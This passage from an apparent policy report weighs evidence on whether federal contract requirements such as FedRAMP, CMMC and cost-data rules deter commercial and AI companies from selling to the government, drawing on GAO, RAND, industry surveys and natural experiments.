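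Commercial buying was one of the six, and only one company responded on it. It described three cases where the department had questioned whether a product was commercial after a contracting officer had already classified it that way. The disputes cost the company about $200,000, $45,000 and $140,000. One took ten months to resolve and another took five. The department eventually agreed that all three products were commercial, but it then asked for more pricing data in two cases and for the right to audit the supplier's facility in the third.

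Three cases from one company cannot show how common such disputes are, and Husband and Nicholls did not claim they could. They noted that the complaints matched what industry associations often said, and they thought the dissatisfaction came mainly from uncertainty. In these cases, the company spent its money proving that it qualified for the simplified rules, so deleting clauses from those rules would not have helped.

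The study also estimated that the Truth in Negotiations Act cost no more than about 1.8% of contract value, and much less on very large contracts. Among the older estimates, three companies in GAO's 1994 review had estimated that the law added an average of 7% to their costs, while Coopers & Lybrand put the figure at 1.3% of value-added costs. These percentages have different bases, but that does not explain the gap. Estimates of this law's cost were lower when researchers collected the data more carefully. Even so, Husband and Nicholls found too little evidence either to recommend raising the law's dollar threshold or to establish that its benefits exceeded its costs.

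Program managers at the Defense Department had long complained about the work of complying with rules. RAND wanted records rather than opinions, so its researchers designed an online tool for staff at the department's program offices, which manage weapons programs, to log the hours they spent on particular rules. RAND's *Measuring the Statutory and Regulatory Constraints on Department of Defense Acquisition*, published in 2007, concluded that staff "do not spend inordinate amounts of time" on compliance. The researchers also could not find any area where simpler rules would save significant money or improve results.

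This finding covers only the government's side. Program offices don't prepare a contractor's accounts or pay for its audits, so their hours don't directly measure a supplier's costs. The study does show that people who work under rules can sincerely overestimate the time those rules take. Contractors' staff could do the same, although nobody appears to have logged their hours in the same way.

### Two requirements for technology suppliers

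There is better evidence for two security requirements that technology companies often meet. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security standards for cloud services that agencies use. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how defense contractors protect government information on their own computer systems.

| Requirement | Who pays | Estimated cost |
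|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | Cloud provider | $300,000 to $3.7 million |
| Sponsoring a FedRAMP authorization | Federal agency | Mostly $69,000 to $400,000 |
| CMMC Level 1 self-assessment | Contractor | Nearly $6,000 for a small firm, about $4,000 for a larger one |
| CMMC Level 2 self-assessment, every three years | Contractor | Over $37,000 for a small firm, nearly $49,000 for a larger one |

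For *Cloud Security*, published in January 2024, GAO questioned 13 cloud providers. Eight of them reported FedRAMP costs for 2020 to 2022, which totaled about $12.4 million, an average of roughly $1.5 million. A provider pays for an outside assessor, its own staff and any changes to its service. An agency that sponsors the provider pays to review the security documents and decide whether to approve them.

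The range is wide partly because the providers counted different things. One reported about $367,000, which covered only the assessor. A small business reported $3 million, including labor, the assessor and infrastructure upgrades. Four of the eight providers left out labor and contractor support, so the low end of the range is probably too low.

Much of the expense comes from adapting a commercial product. Eight providers told GAO that changing their services to meet the requirements was costly and slow, and several explained that they had built those services for commercial customers. Four had to duplicate functions, such as finding and fixing security weaknesses, in separate commercial and federal versions, so the cost of this segregation is part of their cost of compliance.

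The process has changed since GAO collected its data. In June 2026 FedRAMP finalized its rules for a faster route called 20x, according to *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full 20x process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one. The moderate level accounted for about three quarters of agencies' FedRAMP use in April 2023. If 20x is also cheaper, GAO's figures overstate what a provider would pay today.

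The Department of Veterans Affairs also clarified in July that a cloud supplier does not need an existing certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This may not reduce the cost of certification, but it could let a supplier delay much of the spending until it has a customer. A company that would not risk $1 million on the chance of a sale might well spend it after winning a contract.

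CMMC costs much less per company but applies to far more companies. The Defense Department put the total at about $4 billion a year, according to GAO, and determined that the rule would significantly affect many small entities. The table's estimates for single assessments come from the department's proposed rule, as reported by DefenseScoop. Level 1 is the basic level. Level 2 applies to more sensitive information, and some Level 2 contracts require an outside assessor.

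These estimates cover the cost of assessing and confirming compliance, but not the cost of the safeguards themselves. The Department of Defense left out the safeguards because contractors already had to protect the information and the program only verifies that they do, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Final Rule Published* (2024). That is reasonable for an established contractor that has followed the earlier rules, but a newcomer must pay for both the safeguards and the assessment. A commentator in SecurityInfoWatch's *Department of Defense CMMC 2.0 final rule published* argued that the department had underestimated the cost of assessment and should have let companies recover the cost of the safeguards too.

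The CMMC requirement began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025, and the Defense Department is phasing it in over three years. Some prime contractors already demand compliance from their subcontractors, according to JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here*. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* reports that the rule is expected to affect 1,104 small entities in the first year and 229,818 by the fourth. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt, so a firm that sells the department only unmodified software may never face the requirement.

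### Fixed costs, costs per sale and liability

Most of the cost of a FedRAMP authorization or a CMMC assessment is fixed. Other costs recur with each contract, including the costs of negotiating, preparing cost data and disputing whether a product is commercial. In GAO's 1994 review, seven companies estimated that a federal contract took an average of six extra months to negotiate.

Such costs burden small sellers most. If a cloud provider spends $1.5 million on FedRAMP authorization, it needs $300,000 a year to recover that over five years, ignoring interest and the cost of keeping the authorization. That is 30% of annual federal sales for a provider that sells $1 million a year to the government, and 0.6% for one that sells $50 million.

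Compliance costs are harder to recover when a company does little federal business. A large company making its first small sale to an agency has the same problem as a small firm, although it can more easily afford to lose money while it builds up sales. Once one agency sponsors a cloud provider, the provider can often spread the cost over several customers, because other agencies can reuse its authorization. In April 2023 about 300 cloud services were authorized, and the 24 largest agencies had used those authorizations 1,478 times, or about five times per service. But four providers told GAO that finding the first agency was difficult.

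At CMMC's basic level, the department expects small firms to pay more in dollars than larger ones. At Level 2, small firms pay less than larger ones, but the cost is still a larger share of their sales. A firm with $500,000 a year in defense sales would spend about 2.5% of that revenue on a $37,000 self-assessment every three years. For a firm with $50 million a year in defense sales, a $49,000 assessment on the same schedule would come to about 0.03%.

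The third kind of cost is liability. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, usually three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the award. Many government-unique terms require a company to certify something, and a false certification can make its later invoices false claims.

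Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. ISI's *CMMC 48 CFR Clears Regulatory Review*, a vendor's guide for defense contractors, is therefore too broad when it warns of consequences for noncompliance that is "intentional or not." A company may still have to pay lawyers to show that its mistake was honest.

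Unlike a fixed cost, liability grows with the value of a company's contracts. If a company with a $10 million contract estimates a 1% chance of losing three times the contract's value, its expected liability is $300,000. With a $100 million contract and the same chance, it is $3 million. These figures are invented, and the government's loss is usually less than the full contract price. A company can lower the risk by spending more on compliance, which turns part of its liability into a fixed cost.

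None of the cost studies produced a reliable figure for this risk, which may matter more to a newcomer than its average size suggests. An established contractor has lawyers who know which certifications cause trouble, but a commercial firm reading the terms for the first time may have to guess, and may overestimate the risk. Ordinary compliance costs can be just as hard to estimate. A GAO representative told Federal News Network that not knowing the price of FedRAMP authorization would "probably" scare providers away.

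### When the government pays

A supplier does not necessarily bear the costs it reports. GAO warned in 1994 that its figures measured additional costs to companies, not necessarily to the Defense Department. Coopers & Lybrand concluded that the department paid the premium through higher prices. The National Defense Industrial Association, which represents defense contractors, likewise argues in *Legislative and Regulatory Burdens* that taxpayers bear the cost of unnecessary requirements.

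If suppliers pass their compliance costs on to the government, taxpayers have a good reason to want wasteful rules removed. But this weakens the claim that those rules drive suppliers away, because a dollar the taxpayer covers is not a loss to the supplier.

How much of the compliance cost a supplier can pass on to the government depends largely on its competitors. If every bidder needs the same certification, all of them can raise their prices. If some bidders already have it, a newcomer that adds the cost of certification to its price may lose the contract. Commercial suppliers are also limited because a contracting officer has to find the price fair and reasonable, and will often compare it with what private customers pay. A supplier with a separate federal version can justify a higher price more easily than one selling the same product to everyone.

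The timing of costs also matters, because a company that pays for certification before bidding can recover the money only if it wins a contract. Compliance costs are therefore most likely to deter newcomers that expect few federal sales, must pay before they can bid and face rivals that have already paid.

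## What companies say keeps them away

Premise 3 is that suppliers respond to costly clauses by staying away from the federal market. Most of the evidence comes from asking companies. They object to government-specific terms but complain more about complicated bids, slow decisions and officials who do not answer questions. Some companies that complained were competing for large defense contracts within a few years.

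### Two sets of interviews

GAO interviewed 12 innovative companies that did not typically sell to the Defense Department for *Military Acquisitions* (2017). It chose them by size, type of technology and amount of defense business. Their representatives described six challenges that deterred them from selling to the department or developing products for military use. One was government-specific contract terms. The others were the department's complex process, concerns about intellectual property, unstable budgets, long contracting timelines and inexperienced contracting staff.

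According to GAO, these challenges together led companies to avoid defense business or to believe they could use their resources better elsewhere. A company can believe that and still sell to the department, so the finding covers reluctant suppliers as well as companies that stayed away. The finding also does not separate the effect of contract terms from the effects of the other five challenges.

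One of the 12 companies studied its own costs and found that a proposal for a defense contract took 25 full-time employees 12 months and cost millions of dollars. For a similar product, a commercial contract took three part-time employees two months and cost thousands. The defense proposal used more than 50 times as much staff time. These figures come from one company, and clauses are only part of what makes a proposal expensive, since bidders may also have to answer detailed specifications and justify their prices.

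For its 2014 study, RAND interviewed smaller suppliers in three industries where the department wanted innovation: navigation and detection instruments, custom programming, and research and development. It contacted 141 firms that had registered to sell to the government but had less than $500,000 in defense contracts. Only 16 (11%) agreed to an interview. Those 16 had a median of about $150,000 in defense contracts.

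RAND's interviewees most often complained that they could not get answers from the department about technical requirements, their own qualifications or why their bids had failed. One said that "you cannot talk to a contracting officer," no matter how often you called or wrote.

The next most common complaint was about bidding. Firms said a successful bidder needed to know the Federal Acquisition Regulation as well as a contracting officer did. They put the cost of a bid at $25,000 to $1 million. Even $25,000 would be about a sixth of the value of the median firm's defense contracts. One firm said its bids to the state of California were typically a third the size of its defense bids.

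The other two common complaints were about contract administration and slow funding. Correcting a mistake in a contract could take months or years, and audit backlogs could delay final payments for just as long. Small firms struggled to pay their staff between submitting a bid and receiving the first payment.

### How much of the complaint is about contract terms

The two groups of companies described many of the same problems. The last column of this table gives a rough judgment of whether removing government-unique clauses would solve them.

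| Complaint | GAO's 12 companies | RAND's 16 companies | Would fewer clauses help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated buying and bidding process | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Slow contracting or funding | Yes | Yes | A little |
| Poor access and communication | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Contract administration and late payment | Not listed | Yes | Partly |
| Unstable budgets | Yes | Less often | No |
| Inexperienced contracting staff | Yes | Not raised | No |
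| Government-specific terms | Yes | Less often, mainly accounting rules | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Yes | Less often | Yes, if the clause on data rights changed |

Only two of GAO's six challenges are directly about contract terms, and none of RAND's four common barriers is. The categories overlap somewhat, because clauses add to procedure. Having fewer rules can make an offer cheaper to prepare and may help officials work faster. But cutting clauses would not stabilize the defense budget or make officials respond to companies.

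Earlier research followed a similar pattern. RAND reviewed five discussions of barriers to new suppliers, dating from 2003 to 2012. Four mentioned cumbersome bidding, four mentioned poor communication, and only two mentioned the government's special accounting procedures. In the 2003 study, a supplier said it could find a General Motors plant if it wanted to sell to the company, but would not get through the gate of a military base.

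The same review contains a stronger example. Jacques Gansler wrote in a 2011 book on the defense industry that three large commercial firms, Hewlett-Packard, 3M and Corning, had declined to join important defense research projects. He blamed complex government rules, including special accounting practices and requirements that subcontractors also follow defense regulations. The deterrence argument predicts such refusals. However, commercial purchases are exempt from some accounting rules that can apply to research projects.

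Companies can also object to rules that do not apply to them. Some of RAND's interviewees complained about accounting requirements, but Defense Department staff told RAND that most contracts with such firms were too small to require a separate certified accounting system. The staff also insisted that contracting specialists did answer questions. RAND heard from only three of the 19 officials it contacted, so their account is no more reliable than the suppliers'. If a firm stays away because it misunderstands a rule, explaining the rule clearly might help more than repealing it.

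### What larger surveys asked

Most of the larger surveys do not ask firms about their own decisions. MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the Defense Department, commissioned an online survey of 1,004 people familiar with defense purchasing and reported the results in *Breaking Barriers in Defense Acquisition* (2025). Only 405 of the respondents worked in the private sector, while 352 were military and government staff and 247 came from places such as universities and think tanks.

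MITRE asked which factors "contribute most to the challenges faced by non-traditional contractors." The most common answer was inflexible and complex processes (57%), followed by cost-type contracts (36%), under which the government reimburses a supplier's costs, and supply chain reliability (34%). Agencies may not use cost-type contracts in commercial buying, so firms selling commercial products should not encounter them.

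Most respondents were therefore judging the difficulties of other organizations. Their views also varied widely by job. Between 54% and 59% of executives at small and medium-sized businesses thought well of the purchasing system's efficiency, speed and effectiveness, compared with about 80% to 90% of every other group. The pooled results give less weight to the people most likely to know what a small supplier faces.

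MITRE's *2026 State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026) asked 1,235 respondents, about half of them from the private sector, the same question about barriers. Complexity and inflexibility again came first, at 54%, down three points from the earlier survey. That fall is too small to show a real change, because each survey has a margin of error of three points.

A change in wording probably explains much of the difference between another pair of results. In 2025, 76% of respondents thought excessive barriers were likely to discourage nontraditional contractors from participating or make them drop out. In 2026, 77% thought qualified nontraditional contractors were likely to participate despite the barriers. Someone could hold both views, expecting a firm to be frustrated by the process but still bid. Recent reforms may also have made people more optimistic, and 79% expected the reforms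 to reduce barriers.

The National Defense Industrial Association surveys its members and government employees for its annual *Vital Signs* report. In *Vital Signs 2026* (Stewart 2026), the issues that private-sector respondents found most pressing were complex and slow procurement (66%) and the federal budget process (55%). The "burden and risk of compliance with government contracting requirements" came third, at 50%, up from 23% a year earlier.

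That increase is the best support for the deterrence argument in any of the large surveys, because compliance is close to what the Section 809 Panel complained about. It is also odd, because concern about compliance more than doubled even though the 2025 rewrite had cut the clauses for commercial buying. One possible reason is that CMMC, the cybersecurity certification program, began to appear in defense contracts. That one requirement could easily add more cost than companies saved from the removal of dozens of cheap ones.

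Schwartz (2026), a senior fellow at the association, gave Congress an example of that expense in *Statement of Moshe Schwartz*. A company with an annual budget of $3 million spent $100,000 on the certification one year and is spending another $100,000 on the audit the next, more than 3% of its budget each year. He called the program a barrier to small businesses entering or remaining in defense work.

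The increase could also come partly from a change in who answered. Stewart reports a record number of respondents but no response rate, and the association draws on its own members. NDIA's 2024 edition had 1,397 responses, 568 of them from government employees. Most companies that belong to a defense trade association have already decided to take part in the market, so their answers are much better evidence of what annoys suppliers than of what keeps other companies out.

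Schwartz also quoted a question that comes closer to separating rules from procedure. The association asked companies, "What do you find most difficult about government processes?" The burden of the acquisition process and paperwork drew 56%, and regulation drew 33%. Regulation is clearly a substantial concern, though a question about "processes" is likely to draw answers about process. The question also doesn't cover whether the difficulty made any company stop selling to the government.

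### What AI companies said

In *Making the Pentagon an Even More Attractive Customer for AI Upstarts*, Bowne reports a survey of AI companies on what would make them refuse defense work. Bowne identified 370 US-based companies whose products might have a defense use, and 111 of them (30%) completed the survey. The results appeared in February 2021, before most frontier developers had any significant federal business. About 84% of the companies would have counted as small businesses for a defense contract.

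The companies considered the Defense Department an attractive customer, but its terms and processes made it less so. Some 91% agreed that the department "is an attractive customer to my company," and none strongly disagreed. But only four companies thought that barriers to entry were low, and only five found competing for a contract simple. By nearly four to one, respondents agreed that the department would be more attractive than a commercial buyer if the two had the same terms and processes.

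Companies threatened refusal most clearly over intellectual property. 55% said they would not work with the department if a contract gave it unlimited rights in their technical data or software. Such rights let the government use and share the material for any purpose. Government purpose rights limit sharing to government work, but 28% would refuse even those. One clause can evidently matter more to a technology company than the total number of clauses, particularly if that clause lets competitors see what the company sells.

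Those answers, however, describe a hypothetical contract. A company selling finished software under the commercial rules would seldom face a demand for unlimited rights, because the license it offers the public generally applies. The department can also negotiate over data rights. The introduction to Bowne's interviews with leaders of 15 AI companies, in *Industry Perspectives on Contracting With the Defense Department*, lists flexibility on intellectual property, direct contact with buyers and agreements outside the FAR among the attributes that could make the department attractive to them.

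Some companies in the survey had also found ways to sell to the government despite their objections. About 37% were defense contractors with separate government divisions or employees. Having a separate sales team falls short of fully separating their government business, but it is a step toward that rather than toward leaving the government market.

Companies can also refuse one use of their technology and still sell to the customer. Only 9% of Bowne's respondents said possible use on a weapon system would stop them from working with the department. Most of that group already supplied it with AI and had a positive opinion of it overall. An objection to particular terms or uses therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a company will sell the department anything.

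### Companies that left

Asking former suppliers why they left avoids some of the problems with hypothetical questions. Schwartz told Congress that the defense industrial base was shrinking, partly because many companies had chosen not to work with the department. Hyatt and Everhart (2024) tested that explanation in *The “Shrinking” Defense Industrial Base* by asking companies why they had left.

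The researchers, from George Mason University, looked for companies that had held a defense contract but later disappeared from the contract records. In 2023 they emailed 45,297 of them and received 1,037 responses, a response rate of about 2%. After removing incomplete answers and companies that had not left or were unsure, they had 679 companies to study. About three quarters of these had less than $5 million in annual revenue and fewer than 50 employees.

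The main reasons were as follows.

| Main reason for no longer holding a prime contract | Companies | Share of 679 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped bidding because of something unfavorable about working with the department | 165 | 24% |
| Still bidding but had not won anything | 127 | 19% |
| The contract was only ever a one-time purchase | 78 | 11% |
| The department stopped seeking the product or service | 78 | 11% |
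| Became only a subcontractor | 59 | 9% |

About a quarter of the departures therefore fit a broad version of premise 3, that something about the department drives suppliers away. Hyatt and Everhart raise the share to about a third by adding companies that became subcontractors and others that were still bidding but had complaints. Many of the subcontractors cited problems with being a prime contractor. One wrote that "the weight of the paperwork often outweighed the equipment being sold." But subcontractors still supply the department, so they have not left the market.

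The researchers asked companies with complaints to name the causes, and 179 companies gave 286 answers. They cited bureaucracy 81 times and the solicitation process 74 times, and 110 companies cited at least one of the two.

Companies cited specific requirements less often. They mentioned pricing rules 23 times, accounting requirements 22, the DFARS 19, cybersecurity 18 and intellectual property once. Even if each of these 83 complaints came from a different company, they would account for only 12% of the 679 departures. The real share could be higher, because "bureaucracy" is a vague answer that may include frustration with clauses, but it would have to be several times higher for contract terms to be the main reason companies left.

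The survey has weaknesses. Hyatt and Everhart had to reclassify many answers marked "other," which raised the number of companies that left because of something unfavorable from 112 to 165. They estimate a margin of error of five points, but that assumes the 2% who replied resemble the 98% who did not. They checked for differences between the groups, but no such check can rule out a difference in how strongly people felt about the department. The survey also came more than two years before CMMC began appearing in contracts, so the 18 mentions may understate how much cybersecurity rules matter now.

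Hyatt and Everhart also estimate that about half of the apparent departures (plausible range 34% to 64%) should not count, because the companies were still bidding, had become subcontractors, had only ever expected one contract or appeared in the data under another identity. Counts of lost suppliers, like those the Section 809 Panel cited, therefore probably exaggerate how many companies chose to leave.

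The former contractors probably differed from the AI companies on intellectual property because of which companies were asked. Much of the former-contractor group consisted of small manufacturers and service firms, and many may have had little valuable software or technical data to protect. The group would also leave out companies that refused a demand for their data before signing, since they never became contractors.

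### Who is missing from the evidence

None of these studies properly covers companies that have never considered selling to the government. RAND deliberately left out firms that had not registered to sell, describing them as a second layer of study. Bowne included 18 companies that had never competed for a government contract, but left out AI companies that appeared to work only in fields such as advertising or entertainment. Hyatt and Everhart could survey only companies that had won a contract.

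It is hard to predict how this gap affects the survey results. The best examples of deterrence would be companies that looked at the rules and decided not to sell to the government, and the surveys mostly miss them. But the surveys also miss companies that stayed out for reasons unrelated to contract terms.

Suppliers have as much incentive to exaggerate in these interviews and surveys as in the panel's stakeholder meetings, but they also have some reason to hold back criticism. RAND promised its interviewees anonymity because they might fear losing contracts if they were critical. Bowne also promised confidentiality, but companies answering an Air Force lawyer's questions may still have softened their criticism of a possible customer.

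These biases matter less when we compare complaints with each other. A company that wants sympathy can exaggerate its trouble with clauses as easily as its trouble with delays, yet procedural complaints rank first in almost every study that compares the two. The agreement across different samples makes that ranking more credible than any single percentage.

### What GAO's interviewees did later

A company's later behavior is the best check on its complaint. Inside Defense identified Amazon Web Services, Cylance, Liquid Robotics, Microsoft and Palantir as five of the companies in GAO's 2017 study. At least three of the five later pursued or won substantial government business.

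Amazon Web Services competed for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, a major Pentagon cloud computing purchase, according to DoD OIG's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). By February 2019, Microsoft had a $480 million contract to supply the Army with augmented reality headsets. Bowne notes that Microsoft kept the contract even though employees had asked it to withhold the headsets. Dubach's comparison of defense and AI companies puts the government share of Palantir's revenue at 53.7%. That figure comes from a personal website and is not limited to the Defense Department, but a company with that share depends on government customers.

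These cases show that a company can report serious deterrents to auditors and still seek the work. For a large technology company, a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars can justify a lot of paperwork. The complaints may still have been accurate, since the companies might have entered the market sooner, charged less or offered more products if the terms had been easier.

Three companies also cannot represent all 12. GAO selected firms with little defense business, so some were likely to sell more later regardless of any changes to the rules. A small company that gave up after its interview would also be much harder to trace than one that won big contracts, which leave public records.

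## What suppliers did when the rules changed

Premise 4 is that removing clauses brings suppliers in and adding them drives suppliers out. Testing it requires evidence of what suppliers did when a rule changed or applied to only some contracts. No published study appears to isolate the effect of one government-unique clause on whether commercial firms enter or leave the federal market. The closest studies examine other kinds of rules, and their results differ widely.

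### The ideal test

An ideal test would take many similar commercial purchases and randomly choose which contracts include a particular clause. Researchers would then count how many firms bid, how many of them were new to the government, and how many existing suppliers stopped bidding. The choice should be random because agencies tend to add clauses to large or sensitive purchases, which attract different bidders anyway.

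Statutes impose most of the clauses, so agencies cannot easily run this test, and researchers look for situations that resemble it. Some rules apply only above a contract value threshold, so researchers can compare contracts just below it with those just above it. Other rules change for one group of contracts but not for a similar group. A simple before-and-after comparison is weaker, because budgets and demand change too.

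| Rule or program | Comparison | Main difference from the ideal test |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule on cost data | Contracts just above and just below a dollar threshold | Commercial purchases are exempt |
| Minimum wages on Kentucky road projects | State projects, where the rule ended, and federal projects, where it continued | Road builders have few private customers |
| Pricing clause in medical research agreements | Before and after removal | No comparison group, and the agreements were not purchases |
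| Texas ban on banks with certain policies | Before and after the ban | A state law that excluded banks outright |
| Air Force research competitions | Narrow winners and narrow losers | The contract clauses did not vary |

### A federal rule that led to more bids

*Show Your Hand* (Nathan, 2024), the closest study of a single federal requirement, examines the Truth in Negotiations Act, which Coopers & Lybrand ranked as the second-largest cost driver in 1994. Above a set contract value, a contracting officer who expects only one bid must normally obtain detailed cost data from the supplier. Below it, the officer may rely on personal judgment that the price is fair. The paper compares contracts on either side of this threshold.

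Contracts above the threshold attracted more bids than those below it, although they should have attracted fewer if the requirement deterred suppliers. The share with multiple bids was 4.4 percentage points higher, and the share open to only one supplier was 3.9 points lower. Most of the practitioners and officials whose views Nathan gathered had expected the rule to discourage competition.

The increase in bids is mainly explained by contracting officers' incentives. Cost data take time to collect and check, and the law waives the requirement when an officer expects at least two bids, so officers had a reason to open more contracts to competition. The increase came mostly from contracts where suppliers did not have to submit the data, so the study does not show that suppliers do not mind submitting them. The extra bids Nathan counted could also have come from firms that already sold to the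 government.

### A wage rule whose repeal changed little

Kentucky used to set minimum pay for each type of construction job on state-funded projects. It repealed the rule in January 2017, but a similar federal rule still applied to federally funded projects. *Prevailing Wage Repeal, Highway Construction Costs, and Bid Competition in Kentucky* (Duncan, Gigstad and Manzo, 2022) compared 2,155 paving projects from 2014 to 2020. About 65% of the contractors in the sample had bid on both kinds of project, so the study comes close to observing the same suppliers with and without a rule.

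After the repeal, the number of bidders on state projects rose by an estimated 1.7% relative to federal ones. This is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the margin of error runs from about 13% fewer bidders to 19% more. Bidder numbers on state and federal projects had also been following different trends before the repeal, which weakens the comparison. Two of the three authors worked for policy institutes.

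Their result matches earlier research. Duncan and colleagues reviewed five peer-reviewed studies of wage rules and bidding, and none had found fewer bidders under the rules. But a paving company has few private customers for highways, so it may have to accept whatever terms the government sets. A software company with a large private market can refuse more easily.

### A pricing clause that NIH removed

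Supporters of the deterrence argument often cite a clause that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, used from 1989 to 1995 in its cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Companies work with government scientists under these agreements. The clause called for a reasonable relationship between a resulting product's price, the public money invested in it and the public's health needs. It could therefore affect what a company charged all its customers, a potentially large spillover cost.

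When NIH dropped the clause in April 1995, its director, Harold Varmus, said the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations." New agreements then rose from 32 in 1995 to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. The increase looks like strong evidence that removing a clause attracts companies.

Most of the increase came from a change in what NIH counted. Love (2021) pointed out in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* that the agency had introduced a new type of agreement in 1996 for transferring research materials. It signed 121 of these in 1997. It signed 32 standard agreements that year, the same number as in the last year of the clause.

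Over a longer period, the number of standard agreements rose modestly, from an average of 32 a year between 1990 and 1995 to about 40 a year between 1996 and 2000, according to Love's annual figures. But NIH's average budget grew by about half between those periods, so the number of agreements per budget dollar fell.

The number of agreements had roughly doubled each year until 1989 and stopped growing once the clause was in use, which fits the idea that the clause deterred companies. But rapid growth did not resume after the clause was removed, and the early increase may just have been the start of a new program. Love was arguing for pricing conditions, but the annual counts are NIH's own. They cannot show whether particular companies refused to sign, which may be what Varmus meant.

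### A Texas condition that drove out five banks

The clearest case of suppliers leaving over a contract condition comes from Texas, which in September 2021 barred its municipalities from contracting with banks that restrict funding to oil and gas or firearms companies. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) found that five of the largest municipal bond underwriters, which sell governments' new bonds to investors, then left the state. The five, which included JP Morgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, had handled about 35% of Texas municipal debt before 2021, and their share fell to zero in the month of the ban.

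Garrett and Ivanov estimated that the five banks' exit would cost the buyers, Texas municipalities, an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. Borrowing costs rose by up to 0.41 percentage points for those that had previously sold most of their bonds through the five banks. Even in a large market, the remaining underwriters did not fully replace the ones that left.

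The participation condition helps explain why the banks left. To keep their Texas business, they would have had to change policies that applied to their customers everywhere. Texas accounted for only 7.7% of the five banks' bids nationwide, compared with 21.1% for other underwriters, so the five had less to gain from staying. A bank with a restrictive lending policy also had more to give up.

But 57 of the 62 underwriters that regularly bid in Texas stayed after the law took effect. Citigroup, one of the five that left, tried to return within months and underwrote a $1.2 billion airport deal in April 2022. Texas had also passed a similar law in 2017 against banks that restrict credit to companies with ties to Israel, and 42 banks had filed letters confirming that they complied. Many of them probably had no such policy, so they had to change almost nothing to comply.

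The Texas case shows that a condition on company-wide conduct can drive out large suppliers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary government-unique clauses, which add costs but do not disqualify a company because of a policy it wants to keep.

### An Air Force program that attracted different firms

The best-designed study of how to attract new defense suppliers, *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), examined what the government asked for, not the contract clauses. It covered the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which funds research by small companies. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

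The open competitions attracted different applicants. About 9.7% already had venture capital funding, compared with 2.3% of applicants to the conventional competitions. They were more likely to be based around San Francisco, Boston or New York and less likely to have held defense contracts. They were also smaller, averaging 18 employees compared with 23. Their average age was nine years compared with twelve, although this difference could be due to chance.

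The researchers used the program's scoring system to measure how an award affected a firm. Three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the available budget determined the total score needed to win. Firms just above and just below that cutoff were probably much alike, so if the winners later did better, the award was the likely cause. The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program.

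| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the program | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | No significant effect |
| Any patent | Up 8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Highly original patent | Up 7 points | No significant effect |
| Repeated awards from the same program | No effect | Some increase, on weak evidence |

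The first result matters most here. About one in six firms in the sample later won a defense contract outside the program, so an increase of 11.4 percentage points is large. Howell and colleagues advise caution about the exact figure, but the effect remained in a range of other tests.

Attracting better firms does not seem to be the only reason the open competitions worked, because the open approach seems to have helped even firms that were already willing to apply under the old one. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by 15.1 percentage points. The researchers' overall results were also similar when they allowed for each firm's age, size and type of technology. Within the conventional competitions, those with less specific topics led to more patents than the narrower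 ones.

Open awards were also smaller and shorter. They were worth about $50,000 for three months of work, while conventional awards were about $150,000 for nine months. The smaller awards make the open competitions' better results more impressive, but the shorter schedule may itself have appealed to startups.

Anduril, a defense technology company founded in 2017, received its first federal contract through an open competition in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in defense contracts, and in 2024 it beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin to a place in a program for drone aircraft. But Anduril was built to sell military technology, so it would probably have looked for another way to win federal contracts if there had been no open competition.

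The study shows that the government can attract new kinds of firms without changing its contract clauses. This fits the interviews and surveys in which companies complained most about process and communication. Removing clauses might also have an effect, but the study didn't test this because no group faced fewer of them. The study also included only firms that applied, so it doesn't measure how many others read the terms and gave up.

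### Spending on other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements should offer a stronger test, because they let the Defense Department leave out most standard clauses at once. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reported that the department committed $1.8 billion to prototypes and production under these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. If clauses are a major barrier, this growth should have brought in many new suppliers.

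The available data cannot show whether it did. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2024, about 94% of the $62.9 billion committed went to agreements recorded as having significant participation by nontraditional contractors. But the department did not know how much of that money those contractors received. The federal database records their participation only as yes or no, and a single subcontractor that supplies a key technology can be enough to count as yes.

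The 94% figure also partly reflects the law. The department may use an agreement for a prototype only if it meets one of four conditions. These include significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, sharing the cost with industry, and special approval by a senior official. A team led by an established defense company therefore has a good reason to include a nontraditional partner.

Ten vendors accounted for 57% of the money. Four of them manage consortia of companies and research organizations and pass most of what they receive on to members. Another four were Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, which together received about $8.2 billion directly. The last two were Microsoft and AstraZeneca, which both count as nontraditional despite their size.

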